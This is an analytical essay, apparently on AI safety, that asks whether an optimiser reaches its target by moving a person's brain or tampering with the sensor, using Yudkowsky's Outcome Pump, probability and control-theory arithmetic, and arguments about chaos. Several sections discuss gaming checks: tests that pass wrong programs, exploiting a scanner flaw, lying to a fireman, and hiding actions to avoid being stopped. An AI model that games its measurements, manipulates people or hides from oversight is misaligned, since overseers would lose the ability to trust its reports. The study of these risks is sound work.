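# Why an optimiser may reach its target through a brain or a sensor

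## The claim and the thought experiment behind it

An optimiser is any process that selects, among courses of events, those that meet a stated target, whether or not the process thinks or plans. Navigation programs and natural selection are both optimisers. A target usually describes a result but not how to reach it, so an optimiser may meet the target in a way that nobody had in mind. One version of this worry concerns systems in which a small change has a large effect. The human brain may be such a system, because a faint stimulus can decide what a whole body does next. A measuring device may be another, because it is built to turn a slight physical difference into a reading. If the easiest way to meet a target runs through somebody's brain, or through the instrument that checks the target, an optimiser that favours easy routes may go that way. The claim comes from an argument over a thought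 experiment about a fire.

### The burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines a wheelchair user whose elderly mother is inside a burning building. The user has an Outcome Pump, a device containing a time machine that resets time unless its sensors detect a chosen outcome. The pump has no mind and makes no plans. If the user sets it to reset time until it detects heads and then tosses a coin, the coin comes up heads. Everything that happens obeys the laws of physics, and if the chosen outcome is too improbable, the pump breaks down before the outcome occurs.

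The user can also grade outcomes instead of accepting or rejecting them, by giving each outcome x a reset probability r(x). If P(x) is the probability of x without the pump, the probability with the pump is proportional to P(x) × (1 − r(x)), which has no term for how the outcome comes about. In Yudkowsky's example, heads has a reset probability of 99% and tails 1%. The surviving weights are 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 for heads and 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 for tails, so even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. Only the ratio of survival rates matters. Given a machine that pays out money, a user could set a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. Both almost always reset, but the $100 survives ten times as often, so the pump favours large sums even when the user doesn't know the largest attainable sum.

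The pump can't take instructions in English, so the user relies on its 3D scanners and pattern-matching software. They hold up a photograph of the mother, let the device pick out her whole body, and set the reset probability to fall as she gets farther from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air, away from the building's former centre. This scores better than a rescue on foot that leaves her on the pavement. The explosion kills her, but the setting had no term for whether she was alive. Yudkowsky gives no figures for this setting. They matter because rescues are much more common than explosions, and a more common outcome can remain more likely even if it scores lower.

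The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Under every setting, the pump resets any future in which the user presses the button, with probability nearly 1. This is supposed to exclude outcomes that would upset the user badly enough. But as the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills them. Because they never press it, the button doesn't trigger a reset.

Suppose the user tries again and forbids outcomes that scatter the building over a large volume. Now the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky thinks there is no natural point at which to stop adding such patches. Each one records a single judgement of the user's, and a full set would amount to a lookup table of the user's opinion on every possible course of events. The user cares about the mother's life, but also about her burns, her state of mind, the family dog that might die fetching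 help, and much else that nobody would think to list during a fire. Yudkowsky grants that all of this has a finite Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that would reproduce it) but holds that it is large. He concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", and that a wish-granter is safe only if it shares all of the wisher's criteria.

He argues that people miss the danger because they never consider plans they would rate as extremely bad. He draws a parallel with some early biologists, who expected selection for small subpopulations to produce animals that limited their own breeding. When experimenters enforced such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. Selection involves no malice or foresight, yet it led to an outcome the biologists had overlooked.

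In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay, rejecting other people's use of it as proof that he and MIRI once expected advanced AI to have great trouble understanding human values. He writes that the example is not literally about an AI and that the point concerns the algorithmic complexity of human values, meaning how much one would have to get a superintelligence to want, as opposed to how much it could predict or understand. The distinction also matters for the claim about brains and sensors, because a pump whose scanners could recognise horror on the user's face would still set off the gas main if the setting gave horror no weight.

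### Gas main, sensor or brain

Yudkowsky needs only one terrible route for his argument, and he does not try to show that an explosion is the easiest route. Readers discussed that question later in the comments below the essay, where one guessed that the pump would behave roughly as if it moved particles by the smallest total distance that achieves the outcome. If so, an explosion is likely, while a fire engine arriving five minutes early is very unlikely because it requires a coordinated change on a large scale.

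Another reader kept the idea of the smallest displacement and drew a different conclusion from it. The pump would more probably corrupt the sensor hardware. Or it might alter the firemen's brains so that they decide to come sooner, or the mother's brain so that she jumps. Sensors and brains are both highly sensitive, this reader argued, so small changes to them have large effects. (The same reader added that a machine which samples futures so oddly would itself be the fault, whatever the wish.)

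The first reader doubted the part about brains, arguing that they are highly redundant and work through ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms cross a cell's membrane. Changing a belief or an intention would therefore mean moving a comparatively large amount of matter, whereas a very local rise in temperature might start a chemical chain reaction. Someone replied that neurons are tiny compared with a hole in a gas pipe large enough to cause an explosion, and that nobody controls where the gas goes once it has leaked, so throwing a person clear of the building would take a lot of extra steering. The first reader answered that they meant something much subtler than a hole, with the heat placed exactly where it was needed. Someone else noted that firemen's brains are useful only if firemen are near enough to arrive in time.

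Nobody in this exchange calculated anything, and the first reader called the point about chain reactions a guess. Still, the point separates the amount of energy released from the share that goes in a useful direction, which are easy to confuse. A gas explosion releases an enormous amount of energy for a small trigger, but most of it goes in useless directions, whereas a changed decision releases very little energy, all of which goes into one particular act. The replies concentrated on brains and gas and left the suggestion about the sensor largely unanswered.

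### Terms

Suppose a landlord has to show an inspector a reading of 20 °C on the wall thermometer of a cold flat. The landlord is the optimiser. The *specified outcome*, meaning the target as somebody wrote it down or measured it, is a reading of 20 °C, although the tenants wanted a warm flat.

A *route* is a course of events that ends with the target met or recorded as met. Running the boiler all afternoon is a route, and so is holding a cigarette lighter under the thermometer. The *cost* of a route is what the optimiser gives up to take it, measured in energy, improbability, or effort and risk. For the landlord, the first route uses fuel and the second risks discovery. The Outcome Pump's costs are most naturally measured in improbability.

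A *sensor* is anything whose report decides whether the target counts as met, such as the thermometer. A person can fill the same role as a *judge*, as the inspector does here. A *false acceptance* occurs when the sensor or judge reports success although the wanted event did not happen. *Tampering* means meeting the target by changing the measurement or the judge instead of the thing measured. Using the lighter is tampering, and the inspector's signature on the form is then a false acceptance.

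*Gain* is the size of a change divided by the size of the push that caused it. A light switch has high gain in energy, since the lamp gives out far more energy than the finger puts in. The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell discussed systems of this kind under the name "instability". Gain always refers to a particular output. The lighter has high gain on the reading but almost none on the temperature of the room, because it heats a small bulb and not a whole flat. Calling a system "sensitive" is therefore of little use without specifying which output is meant.

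A *side effect* is a change that is not part of the target and that the optimiser had no reason to avoid, such as the scorch mark on the landlord's wallpaper. In the burning building example, the explosion is the route to the target, and the mother's death is a side effect.

Many systems have low gain. *The ground of optimization*, an essay on optimisation as a property of whole physical systems, contrasts billiard balls with a sleeping dog. If someone moves one ball a few inches while the others are in motion, the balls will probably come to rest in quite different places, but a dog moved a few inches in its sleep still finds its water bowl when it wakes. The essay defines an optimising system as one that, like the dog, tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so despite disturbances.

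A fireman on his way to a fire is an optimising system in this sense, so one would expect him to arrive despite small pushes, which is a difficulty for the claim about brains. But *The ground of optimization* also describes systems that are robust in one place and fragile in another. A robot carrying a vase can cope with many disturbances to the vase and its surroundings, but a few microscopic changes to the right memory registers will send it to a different destination. The claim about brains therefore depends on whether a brain has anything like those registers, and whether a push from outside can reach them.

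### The premises

With these terms the claim comes apart into six premises. After each stands the section that tests it.

1. The target describes a result, or a reading that stands for the result, and leaves the way of reaching it open. (*Check what trained AI systems have done*)
2. Many routes meet the target, including some that its author never considered. (*Check what trained AI systems have done*)
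3. The optimiser selects cheap routes more often than costly ones. (*Decide what counts as a cheap route*; *Limit how hard and how far the optimiser pushes* covers ways of weakening this tendency.)
4. Where a system has high gain, a route through it can be cheap. (*Work out what a small push achieves and whether it can be aimed*)
5. Human brains and sensors have high gain. (*Estimate how easily people can be moved* and *Estimate how easily a measurement can be moved*)
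6. Nothing in the target rules out routes through brains or sensors. (*Remove the gain from moving the person or the sensor*)

These premises are supposed to imply that the optimiser is liable to meet its target through a brain or a sensor. The first two and the sixth come from Yudkowsky's essay, and his case against patches is the main support for the sixth. Whether the third holds depends on how the particular optimiser works. Only the fourth and fifth come from the later argument among readers, and they are the weakest part of the case as it stands. Together they show that a route through a brain or a sensor can require only a small push, but not that it requires a smaller push than the alternatives. A leaking gas main, for example, also has high gain. The fourth premise also needs a condition about aim, because a push that merely changes what a fireman does will usually not make him come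 sooner.

The fifth premise contains two premises, and either can fail without the other. If brains are as redundant as the first reader supposed, sensors may still be easy to move.

### Moving the actor and moving the judge

The claim covers two cases that call for different remedies. In the first, the optimiser influences a person, who then brings about the outcome. The fireman sets out five minutes early and carries the mother down the stairs. She really is outside, and the objection is to what the optimiser did to the fireman's mind. If the optimiser influences the mother instead and she jumps, she is also outside, but possibly with injuries that the target didn't rule out. In the second case, the optimiser influences the device or judge that reports the outcome. The mother stays in the fire while the scanner registers a body a hundred metres away.

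A better scanner would help with the false report but not with the fireman, since a perfect scanner would correctly confirm that the mother had left. Protecting people's minds would not fix a corrupted scanner. A better-worded target would not be enough either. Even a pump with a complete description of human morality would have to rely on some instrument to detect what had happened in the building, and a false reading would satisfy the target as well as a rescue would.

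People can appear in either role. The Regret Button makes the user a judge. The falling beam is a crude way to stop that judge from reporting, and it requires no sensitivity in the user's brain. One reader of the essay proposed making the user's own later satisfaction the pump's whole target, with a long password as proof of it. In that proposal the brain is the sensor. The same reader conceded that a user whose brain had spontaneously rewired itself to hate the mother would also type the password, but thought this far less likely than a proper rescue. Pushing a judge also has to accomplish less than pushing the fireman, because the judge only has to give one wrong verdict, while the fireman has to carry out a long series of actions in the right order in a burning building.

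## Decide what counts as a cheap route

The landlord with the cold flat can get a reading of 20 °C by running the boiler or by holding a lighter under the thermometer. Which is cheaper depends on what he counts. Warming the air in a 50-cubic-metre room by 10 °C takes about 600 kilojoules, while warming the thermometer's bulb takes a few tens of joules, so the lighter needs far less energy. But suppose he counts money instead, and the boiler's fuel costs £5, the fine for cheating is £2,000, and the inspector catches one cheat in twenty. The lighter then has an expected cost of £100, so the boiler is cheaper. If the inspector catches only one cheat in a thousand, the expected fine falls to £2 and the lighter is cheaper.

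We can also ask how likely each route is when the landlord does nothing. Suppose a faulty timer runs the boiler all afternoon on one day in a hundred, and the thermometer sticks at 20 °C on one day in ten thousand. If the thermometer reads 20 °C and nobody has interfered, the boiler is about a hundred times as likely to be the cause as a stuck thermometer.

The third premise, that an optimiser selects cheap routes more often than costly ones, therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a measure of cost. Improbability is the natural choice for the Outcome Pump. Physical effort suits systems that are pushed off their usual course. For an agent that makes plans, the cost is the effort, money and time it spends and its risk of being stopped.

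### Improbability

The simplest pump resets time whenever its sensor reports failure, and stops the first time the sensor reports success. Each run is a fresh draw from the *default behaviour*, meaning what would happen, and with what probabilities, if the pump did nothing. Statisticians call this conditioning. The new probability of an accepted course of events is its default probability divided by the total default probability of acceptance. The divisor is the same for every accepted course, so the ratios between their probabilities don't change. If accepted rescues were ten thousand times as likely as accepted explosions by default, they still are with the pump.

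Suppose in a single run the sensor has a one-in-a-million chance of reporting success when nothing has happened, and the gas main has a one-in-ten-million chance of exploding and throwing the mother clear. The result then depends on how likely a rescue was.

| What the sensor accepted | Default chance, rescue fairly likely | Share of accepted runs | Default chance, rescue very unlikely | Share of accepted runs |
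|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 10⁻³ | 99.9% | 10⁻⁹ | 0.1% |
| False acceptance | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ | 91% |
| Explosion | 10⁻⁷ | 0.01% | 10⁻⁷ | 9% |

The sensor becomes the most likely route once the true event is rarer than the sensor's errors. The "true event" here includes anything that really meets the specified outcome, even the explosion, which does put the mother at a distance. Suppose an engineer improves the sensor until it errs once in a trillion runs. False reports almost disappear, but if a rescue has a probability of 10⁻⁹, about 99% of accepted runs are now gas main explosions and 1% are rescues.

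The same arithmetic applies among the rescues. Some begin with a passer-by who happens to be strong, and others with a fireman who happens to set out early. The pump is likely to work through the fireman's brain only to the extent that such early departures were already common compared with the other ways of getting her out.

A breakdown also ends the resetting. Yudkowsky's pump fails mechanically when the outcome is too unlikely. *Time Travel and Computing* (Moravec, 1991) has an earlier version of this idea, in a discussion of computer circuits that send signals back in time. Moravec argues that such a circuit makes near-impossible outcomes likely by ruling out the standard ones, and that some accident would always prevent an attempt to change the known past, perhaps by disabling the time machine. If a pump has a one-in-100,000 chance of breaking in any run, it breaks before it succeeds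 about 1% of the time when rescue is fairly likely and about 90% of the time when rescue is very unlikely. A pump that is more likely to break than its sensor is to err will therefore usually stop working before it delivers a false report, which is useful if the user can see that it has stopped.

Programmers already use a modest real counterpart of the pump. They have a language model write a program, run unit tests on it (checks of its output on a few inputs), and ask for another program if it fails. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that when the tests sometimes pass a wrong program, repetition can't lower the probability that an accepted program is wrong, so accuracy has a ceiling however much computing power the programmer uses. For example, if one in every hundred programs a model writes is correct and two are wrong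 but pass the tests, two thirds of the accepted programs are wrong, however long the model runs.

On two standard sets of programming problems, Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produced more of these false positives, and that no amount of resampling would let them match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model. If a wrong program does enough harm, it is better to give up early, and the best number of attempts was often below ten. The problems left after many failures tend to be those where correct programs are rare, so a program accepted at that stage is the least likely to be correct. The false positives could also have flaws that the tests didn't measure, such as ignoring coding style conventions.

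### The base-rate objection

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay thought this arithmetic refuted it. Rescuers bring people out of burning buildings far more often than explosions throw them out, so the pump will set off the gas main only if its setting strongly favours an explosion over a rescue. The reader concluded that only wishes with a very low prior probability are unsafe.

Under the graded settings, an explosion with probability 10⁻⁷ becomes likelier than a rescue with probability 10⁻³ only if the preference is strong enough that the explosion survives resetting more than ten thousand times as often. If a setting resets 99% of rescues and no explosions, the explosion survives only a hundred times as often, so the rescue is still a hundred times likelier.

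The reader compared two settings. The first allows twenty minutes for the mother to get more than 100 metres away, and resets 99.9% of the runs in which she doesn't. If she has a 10% chance of rescue in that time, about 99% of surviving runs are rescues, and in most of the rest she stays inside. The second setting allows five seconds and resets 99.9999% of failures. Nobody can carry her 100 metres in five seconds, so none of the surviving runs are rescues. With the earlier figures for the sensor and the gas main, she stays inside in about 48% of surviving runs, the sensor errs in another 48%, and the building explodes in the remaining 5% or so. The shorter deadline caused most of the increase in bad outcomes, because it ruled out the ordinary way of succeeding.

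A soft setting also limits what the pump can do. If no outcome has a reset probability above 99.9%, no outcome can become more than a thousand times as likely as it was by default, and an explosion at 10⁻⁷ can't rise above 10⁻⁴. (A quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best fraction of ordinary actions, has a similar guarantee, which *Limit how hard and how far the optimiser pushes* explains.)

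Other readers replied that the pump draws outcomes from physics, not from anyone's expectations, and that a physical system may have far fewer realistic outcomes than an onlooker would suppose. If no fire engine is near when the user presses Enter, small random disturbances over the next five minutes may have almost no chance of bringing one. The objector accepted that one can't use one's own probabilities here, and that the argument fails if physics made the mother's death almost certain. In that case, the pump has to select from such improbable outcomes that perhaps the building does explode.

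People disagree about how much microscopic chance affects large events. In a January 2024 online discussion, *will quantum randomness affect the 2028 election*, Steven Byrnes thought the chance exceeded 0.1%, mainly because he considered 0.1% a very low bar. He gave at least a 10% chance that the election would be close enough for "random-ish things" to decide it. Another participant wondered whether a cosmic ray might give a candidate cancer. Someone else objected that weather is chaotic over such periods but most of society isn't. Even if Byrnes is right, small disturbances have much more time to grow before an election nearly five years away than they do in a fire.

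Much of this disagreement depends on how much of the past the pump holds fixed. One reader pointed out that in Yudkowsky's essay a powerful pump might have aliens turn up at the right moment, who would have had to set out long before anyone pressed Enter. On that reading, the pump can vary anything the user doesn't know, including whether a fire engine is already around the corner. The probability of rescue from the same fire might then be 10⁻³ on one reading and 10⁻⁹ on the other. Yudkowsky doesn't specify in the essay which reading he means.

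The objection is right about the direction of the effect, but it uses the wrong probability. Suppose the wish is that the mother be 100 metres from the building by tomorrow. That may have a default probability of 95%, because if she dies in the fire, somebody will take her body away. If she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving alive, the pump returns her alive only about once in 950 times. Yudkowsky's imaginary wording of a careful wish includes a clause against this. A wish is safe to the extent that the wanted way of fulfilling it is common among all the ways the sensor would register as success, which a high probability for the wish as a whole doesn't guarantee.

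The objection also leaves less for the pump to do. Someone whose mother will probably be rescued has little need for it, and the user in the story takes it out because no rescuer is in sight.

### Physical effort

The pump only discards histories and doesn't push anything, so the question is which remaining history is most probable. Readers who compared gas mains with brains were asking which route needed the smallest displacement of matter, which sounds like a different question. The two questions have the same answer for systems driven by small random disturbances, if effort is measured in a particular way.

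A marble in a bowl on a still table follows a fixed law of motion. If the table trembles, the marble also gets small random kicks. Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, derives the probability of an unusual path in a few steps. Let b be the velocity the undisturbed marble would have at a given point, v its actual velocity there, and ε the strength of the noise, which for simplicity is the same in every direction.

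1. For a short time Δt, the noise has to supply the difference between the two motions, (v − b)Δt.
2. The kicks follow a bell curve, so the probability of one this large is proportional to exp(−|v − b|²Δt / 2ε).
3. Kicks at different moments are independent. Their probabilities multiply, so the exponents add up, and the whole path has a probability of roughly exp(−S/ε), where S = ½∫|v − b|² dt.

S measures effort as the squared departure from undisturbed motion, added up over time. The most likely path to a rare event is the one with the smallest S. The mathematicians Freidlin and Wentzell developed this result into a general theory from 1969 onwards. *Optimal Transition Paths for AMOC Collapse and Recovery* (2023) applies it to a model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. In that model, the optimal path is the one produced by the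 most likely of the forcings that would cause a collapse in the given time.

The path with the lowest S is much more likely than the others only when the noise is weak. Suppose a particle moves only because of noise and must reach one of two doors, at distances 1 and 2, within one unit of time. At constant speed, S is ½ for the near door and 2 for the far one. With a noise strength of 0.1, the near door is more likely by a factor of e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million. With a noise strength of 1, the factor is only about 4.5, and the particle would often reach the far door instead.

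S is zero wherever the system does what it would have done anyway. Once a marble is over the rim of the bowl, it falls without adding to S. A gas explosion can therefore have a low S despite the energy it releases, because only the spark adds to S. The same is true of a fireman, who supplies his own energy once he has decided to leave.

A system's response to a small disturbance doesn't reliably show how hard it is to cause a large change. Yan gives the example of a simulated ecosystem, made up of a resource and its consumers, that can settle into either of two states. It recovers from a slight disturbance almost twice as fast in the second state as in the first, yet it spends more than 64% of its time near the first state when disturbed at random. (The noise in this simulation was stronger than the theory allows, because weaker noise would have made switches between states too rare to observe.)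 Similarly, a brain might recover quickly from small disturbances but still be easy to push into a different decision, or recover slowly but be hard to push.

The link between effort and improbability also holds for whole distributions of histories. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of a distribution Q from a distribution P is the average, under Q, of ln(Q/P). It is zero if the two are identical and grows as Q makes common what P makes rare. Suppose an optimiser may replace the default distribution P with any Q that makes an event E certain. Write P_E for the default distribution conditioned on E. Within E, P equals P_E times P(E), so

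D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖P_E) − ln P(E).

The first term on the right can't be negative and is zero only when Q is P_E. The smallest divergence that makes E certain is therefore −ln P(E), and conditioning on E achieves it. So the pump makes the smallest change to the default distribution that guarantees a favourable report. With base-2 logarithms, this divergence is about 20 bits for a false acceptance with probability 10⁻⁶ and about 30 bits for a rescue with probability 10⁻⁹.

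Chetrite and Touchette (2015), in *Variational and optimal control representations of conditioned and driven processes*, consider a controller that pushes a randomly disturbed system and incurs a penalty equal to the square of the push divided by the noise. This penalty equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered system and the unsteered one. They prove that the controller with the lowest penalty produces the same behaviour as conditioning the unsteered system on the rare event. Their result doesn't require weak noise, but it concerns averages over time and holds in the limit of long times, so it applies only loosely to five minutes of a fire.

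In *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, Kappen uses the same connection to work out how to steer a system. The method simulates many runs without control, weights each run by how well it ended, and takes the weighted average of the random kicks at the start of the runs. That average is the best push to apply now, so the controller deliberately applies the kind of push that occurred by chance in the successful runs.

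The recipe requires the cost of pushing in each direction to be inversely proportional to the noise in that direction. As Kappen observes, control then costs less where the system is noisier. Physical effort needn't follow this rule. A memory cell in a well-shielded scanner may almost never flip by chance, so a route through it has a very high cost for a pump, even though a technician with a laptop can flip it with hardly any energy. If neurons are noisier than the scanner's memory, a pump would be more likely than the technician to go through a brain.

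### The objection that the machine samples oddly

The reader who first proposed brains and sensors as easy routes blamed any bizarre result on the machine's odd sampling rather than on the wish, and thought this weakened the essay. The reader who had expected an explosion replied that physics is also a bizarre, inhuman distribution, as are many others that people might want to sample from.

The pump calculation supports part of the reply. Both columns of the table describe the same machine with the same sampling, and only the default chance of a rescue differs. The machine returns an ordinary rescue in one case and a false reading in the other. An all-or-nothing pump leaves the relative probabilities of the accepted runs unchanged, so it doesn't favour odd runs over ordinary ones among them.

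But the objection is right that the wording of a wish can't settle how the pump weighs possible futures. A pump that weighs them by how far particles have to move may rank the same routes quite differently from one that weighs them by how often they ordinarily happen. The wisher would need to know which pump they had to tell whether a wish was safe. A machine that drew its plans from what decent people usually do at fires could be given a fairly careless wish and still send for a ladder, at least if the wish was one that such people often fulfil. The objector added that people could debate how oddly neural networks sample. The other reader agreed, but guessed that a mature AI built from such networks would optimise in a quite bizarre way, since many of the constraints on it would be physical.

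### What a planning agent pays

An agent that chooses its actions can create a route instead of waiting for one to occur by chance. A pump could get a fireman to leave early only through a coincidence in his nervous system or in what reaches his senses, but an agent can telephone him. The call uses little energy and goes through a channel already used to direct firemen, so it may count as a cheap route even if an early departure with no call was extremely unlikely. A well-meaning person would make the same call, so a cheap route through a brain isn't always objectionable. However, the agent could also lie to the fireman, using about the same amount of energy.

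But the agent first has to find its route. The pump finds a solution by resetting, which takes no work from its user, but somebody who simulates possible futures has to compute every one. Kappen notes that the standard equation for optimal control under noise takes too much memory and computing time to solve when a system has many dimensions. The search method also matters a lot. In one of his examples, a randomly drifting particle has to pass through one of two narrow openings to reach a target. Blind simulation with 100,000 runs produced errors of up to about 6 in the estimated cost, because most runs hit the wall. When he guided the simulation towards the most promising paths, 100 runs reduced the largest error to about 0.1.

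A planner can't use a route that nobody has thought of, however small a push it needs. This favours familiar ways of influencing a brain, such as asking, paying or threatening, over delicate interventions. The planner also has to know enough about the target to aim the push, and predicting its effect can take more resources than the push itself, as *Work out what a small push achieves and whether it can be aimed* explains.

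Exploiting a sensor can save time when the same sensor judges many tasks, even if its flaw takes a long time to find. Suppose an agent needs 100 hours to discover a flaw in a scanner and one minute to exploit it each time, while each honest job takes an hour. For a single job, honest work is much faster. Over 102 or more jobs, finding and exploiting the flaw takes less time in total, and an agent that learns of the flaw from someone else also saves the 100 hours. What an agent learns from a real rescue saves less time on the next one, because the next building has a different staircase.

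Of the things that count against a route, the risk of being stopped is the one other people can control most. The landlord's choice depended on how often the inspector caught cheats, and it could change even if the fuel and the lighter stayed the same. But the agent may be able to reduce this risk by hiding what it does, although hiding takes resources too. It may also delay choosing a route. In another of Kappen's examples, the best policy steers the particle midway between two openings while they are still far off, because noise may push it towards either one, and steers it towards one opening only near the end. An observer who stopped watching early would not know which opening the particle was going to use.

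## Work out what a small push achieves and whether it can be aimed

A route through a fireman's brain or a scanner takes little effort only if a small push there has a large effect, and it is useful only if that effect helps the optimiser reach its target. Physicists have long studied both conditions. Maxwell's *Determinism and Free Will*, a paper he read at Cambridge in February 1873, calls a system stable when an infinitely small change in its present state makes only an infinitely small difference to its future state, and unstable when such a change may make a finite difference within a finite time.

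His examples include a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that sets fire to a forest, and a "little word which sets the world a fighting". He thought that all great human results depend on "taking advantage of these singular states when they occur". But he thought these states are isolated and take up no appreciable part of a life, so human conduct is often predictable, especially in crowds and in people of settled character. He also recognised that a small push can do harm, and wrote that an ill-timed reproof hardens the heart, while the right word at the right time does good.

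We can call a system *steerable* if somebody can push it to a result they choose, rather than just to a different one. The man who gives the ill-timed reproof has a sensitive listener but can't steer him.

### Balances, triggers and chaos

A pencil balanced on its point is unstable. A slight tap decides which way it falls, and gravity supplies the energy. Someone who knows how the pencil is leaning can choose the direction, but the tap works this way only while the pencil is close to upright and does almost nothing once it is lying on the table.

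A touch below a mousetrap's threshold does nothing, and any touch above it releases all the energy in the spring. Whoever sets off the trap needs to know very little about it, but can get only the result its maker built in. The gas main in Yudkowsky's story also releases stored energy, but nobody designed what it does to a person nearby. An alarm bell in a fire station is more like the mousetrap, because the crew has trained to leave when it rings, and a slightly louder bell has the same effect.

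In a chaotic system, nearby states keep separating wherever the system goes, although its motion stays within bounds. In pinball, for example, Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after 12 bounces. The usual measure of this sensitivity is the largest *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which tiny differences grow (Ott, 2006, *Controlling Chaos*). The *Lyapunov time* is the time in which a tiny difference grows by a fixed factor, usually e (about 2.7) but sometimes two.

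Almost any push changes where the pinball ends up, but it is very hard to find one that sends the ball to a particular place a dozen bounces later.

### The least effort

Let x be a system's distance from a balance point, such as how far the pencil leans, and let u be the push at each moment. A simple law of motion is

dx/dt = ax + u.

The number a is the rate at which a departure grows by itself. It is positive for the pencil on its point and negative for a marble in a bowl, which rolls back. If a is zero, the system stays wherever the push leaves it, like a heavy box slid across a floor.

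Suppose the optimiser has a time T to move x from 0 to D, and define effort as u² integrated over time. Because u is the difference between the actual and undisturbed velocities, this is the effort S of the previous section without the factor of ½. We can find the least effort in three steps.

1. A push at time t has a time T − t left in which to grow, so it contributes exp(a(T − t)) times its own size to the final position. That position is the sum of all these contributions, x(T) = ∫exp(a(T − t)) u(t) dt.
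2. For a given effort, the final position is greatest when each push is proportional to its multiplier, exp(a(T − t)). (This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.)
3. Setting x(T) = D gives a least effort of 2aD²/(exp(2aT) − 1), which becomes D²/T as a approaches zero.

The table below gives the results for D = 1 and T = 5. Its last column is the largest error about the starting position that a single plan can tolerate.

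| Growth rate a | Least effort | Largest tolerable error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pencil on its point) | 0.00009 | 0.0067 |
| 0 (box on a floor) | 0.2 | 1 |
| −1 (marble in a bowl) | 2.0 | 148 |

The box needs a steady push of 0.2, which takes an effort of 0.2² × 5 = 0.2. For the pencil, the best push starts at about 0.013 and fades, with 86% of the effort in the first unit of time, because the lean then grows mostly on its own. The marble rolls back, so early pushes are mostly wasted. Its best push starts at 0.013 and rises to 2.0 at the end, with 86% of the effort in the last unit. Extra time hardly helps with the marble, which still needs an effort of 2.0 if T is 50. For the pencil, doubling the time to 10 reduces the effort to about 0.000000004.

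The marble takes about 22,000 times as much effort as the pencil. This supports the fourth premise, that a route through a system with high gain can take little effort. A penalty on effort may therefore hardly discourage such a route. *Limit how hard and how far the optimiser pushes* discusses this problem.

### What the optimiser has to know

The growth that multiplies the push also multiplies any error in the optimiser's estimate of the starting position. If the optimiser makes its plan at the start and carries it out without observing the system again, an initial error of δ becomes a final error of δ·exp(aT). To keep the final error below D, it must know the starting position to within D·exp(−aT), which is 0.0067 for the pencil.

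A single tap at the start that moves x by 0.0067 would also take the pencil to 1, because that displacement grows by the same factor. So the optimiser has to know the pencil's lean to within about the size of its tap. If it waits for a moment when a weaker tap is enough, it has to know the lean correspondingly more precisely. The effects of draughts and vibrations as the pencil falls also grow, so the optimiser has to predict any that are large enough to matter.

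Aiming the marble requires much less precise knowledge of where it starts. The optimiser's estimate of the starting position can be off by 148 times the intended movement, because the bowl removes the error.

### The argument from chaos

People may be hard to steer if uncertainty about the state of a brain grows quickly enough. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from the research group AI Impacts, makes this case. It considers a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that tries to manipulate somebody by simulating their brain. The AI tries many remarks on the simulation, then says the most effective one to the person. But wherever the brain's activity is chaotic, the simulation soon drifts away from the person. According to AI Impacts, even a copy as accurate as physics allows would stop matching the person's behaviour within about a second, so a remark that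 persuaded the copy might fail on the person.

The figure of a second comes from AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), which cites uncertainties that double every 5 to 10 milliseconds in guinea-pig neurons and every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds during epileptic seizures. (*Estimate how easily people can be moved* examines such measurements.) If uncertainty doubles every 0.4 seconds, knowing the starting state ten times more precisely lets the simulation follow the brain for only another 1.3 seconds. To follow it through five minutes of a fire, the AI would have to know the starting state to about 225 more decimal digits than it needs at the end. More intelligence doesn't help, because the AI lacks sufficiently precise measurements.

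AI Impacts compares predicting a person to forecasting the weather. Over long enough periods, a detailed model of the atmosphere predicts worse than averages of past weather, and a simulated brain might likewise predict a person worse than ordinary rules of thumb. If so, a superintelligence would have to manipulate people much as people already do, perhaps with better rules of thumb. Heninger and Aysja Johnson, the main authors, call their list of affected arguments a starting point for discussion. As an obvious check, they suggest looking at the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, but they had not yet done this.

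The argument works well against a plan in which an AI acts once and then waits. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI makes a remark that changes the listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet, which starts a long chain of events that ends with factories that can kill everybody. Each link multiplies the uncertainty from the one before, so the AI would have almost no control over the end of the chain.

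The argument is much weaker against a telephone call to a fireman. The caller only needs to know whether the fireman will leave, not which neurons will fire, and the fireman has trained to leave when somebody reports a fire. His training works like the bowl under the marble, because many different states of his brain lead to the same act. AI Impacts accepts that some behaviour is predictable in this way, either because the relevant parts of the brain aren't chaotic or because their chaos has predictable averages. The argument protects somebody only if the decision in question depends on details that chaos scrambles. The fifth premise, that brains have high gain, requires something similar, because a brain that damps out small differences is hard to move with a faint stimulus.

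*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to arguments of this kind, objects that they prove too much, because the same reasoning would apply to human beings, who plan successfully in the same chaotic world. The important question is how much predictable structure people have yet to discover, and according to the reply there is no principled reason to expect that very little remains. This is a fair point, but it gives no reason to expect much undiscovered structure in brains in particular.

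### Correcting the push along the way

The calculation so far assumes that the optimiser pushes once and then waits. Most real controllers keep measuring the result and correcting their errors, so they need a different calculation.

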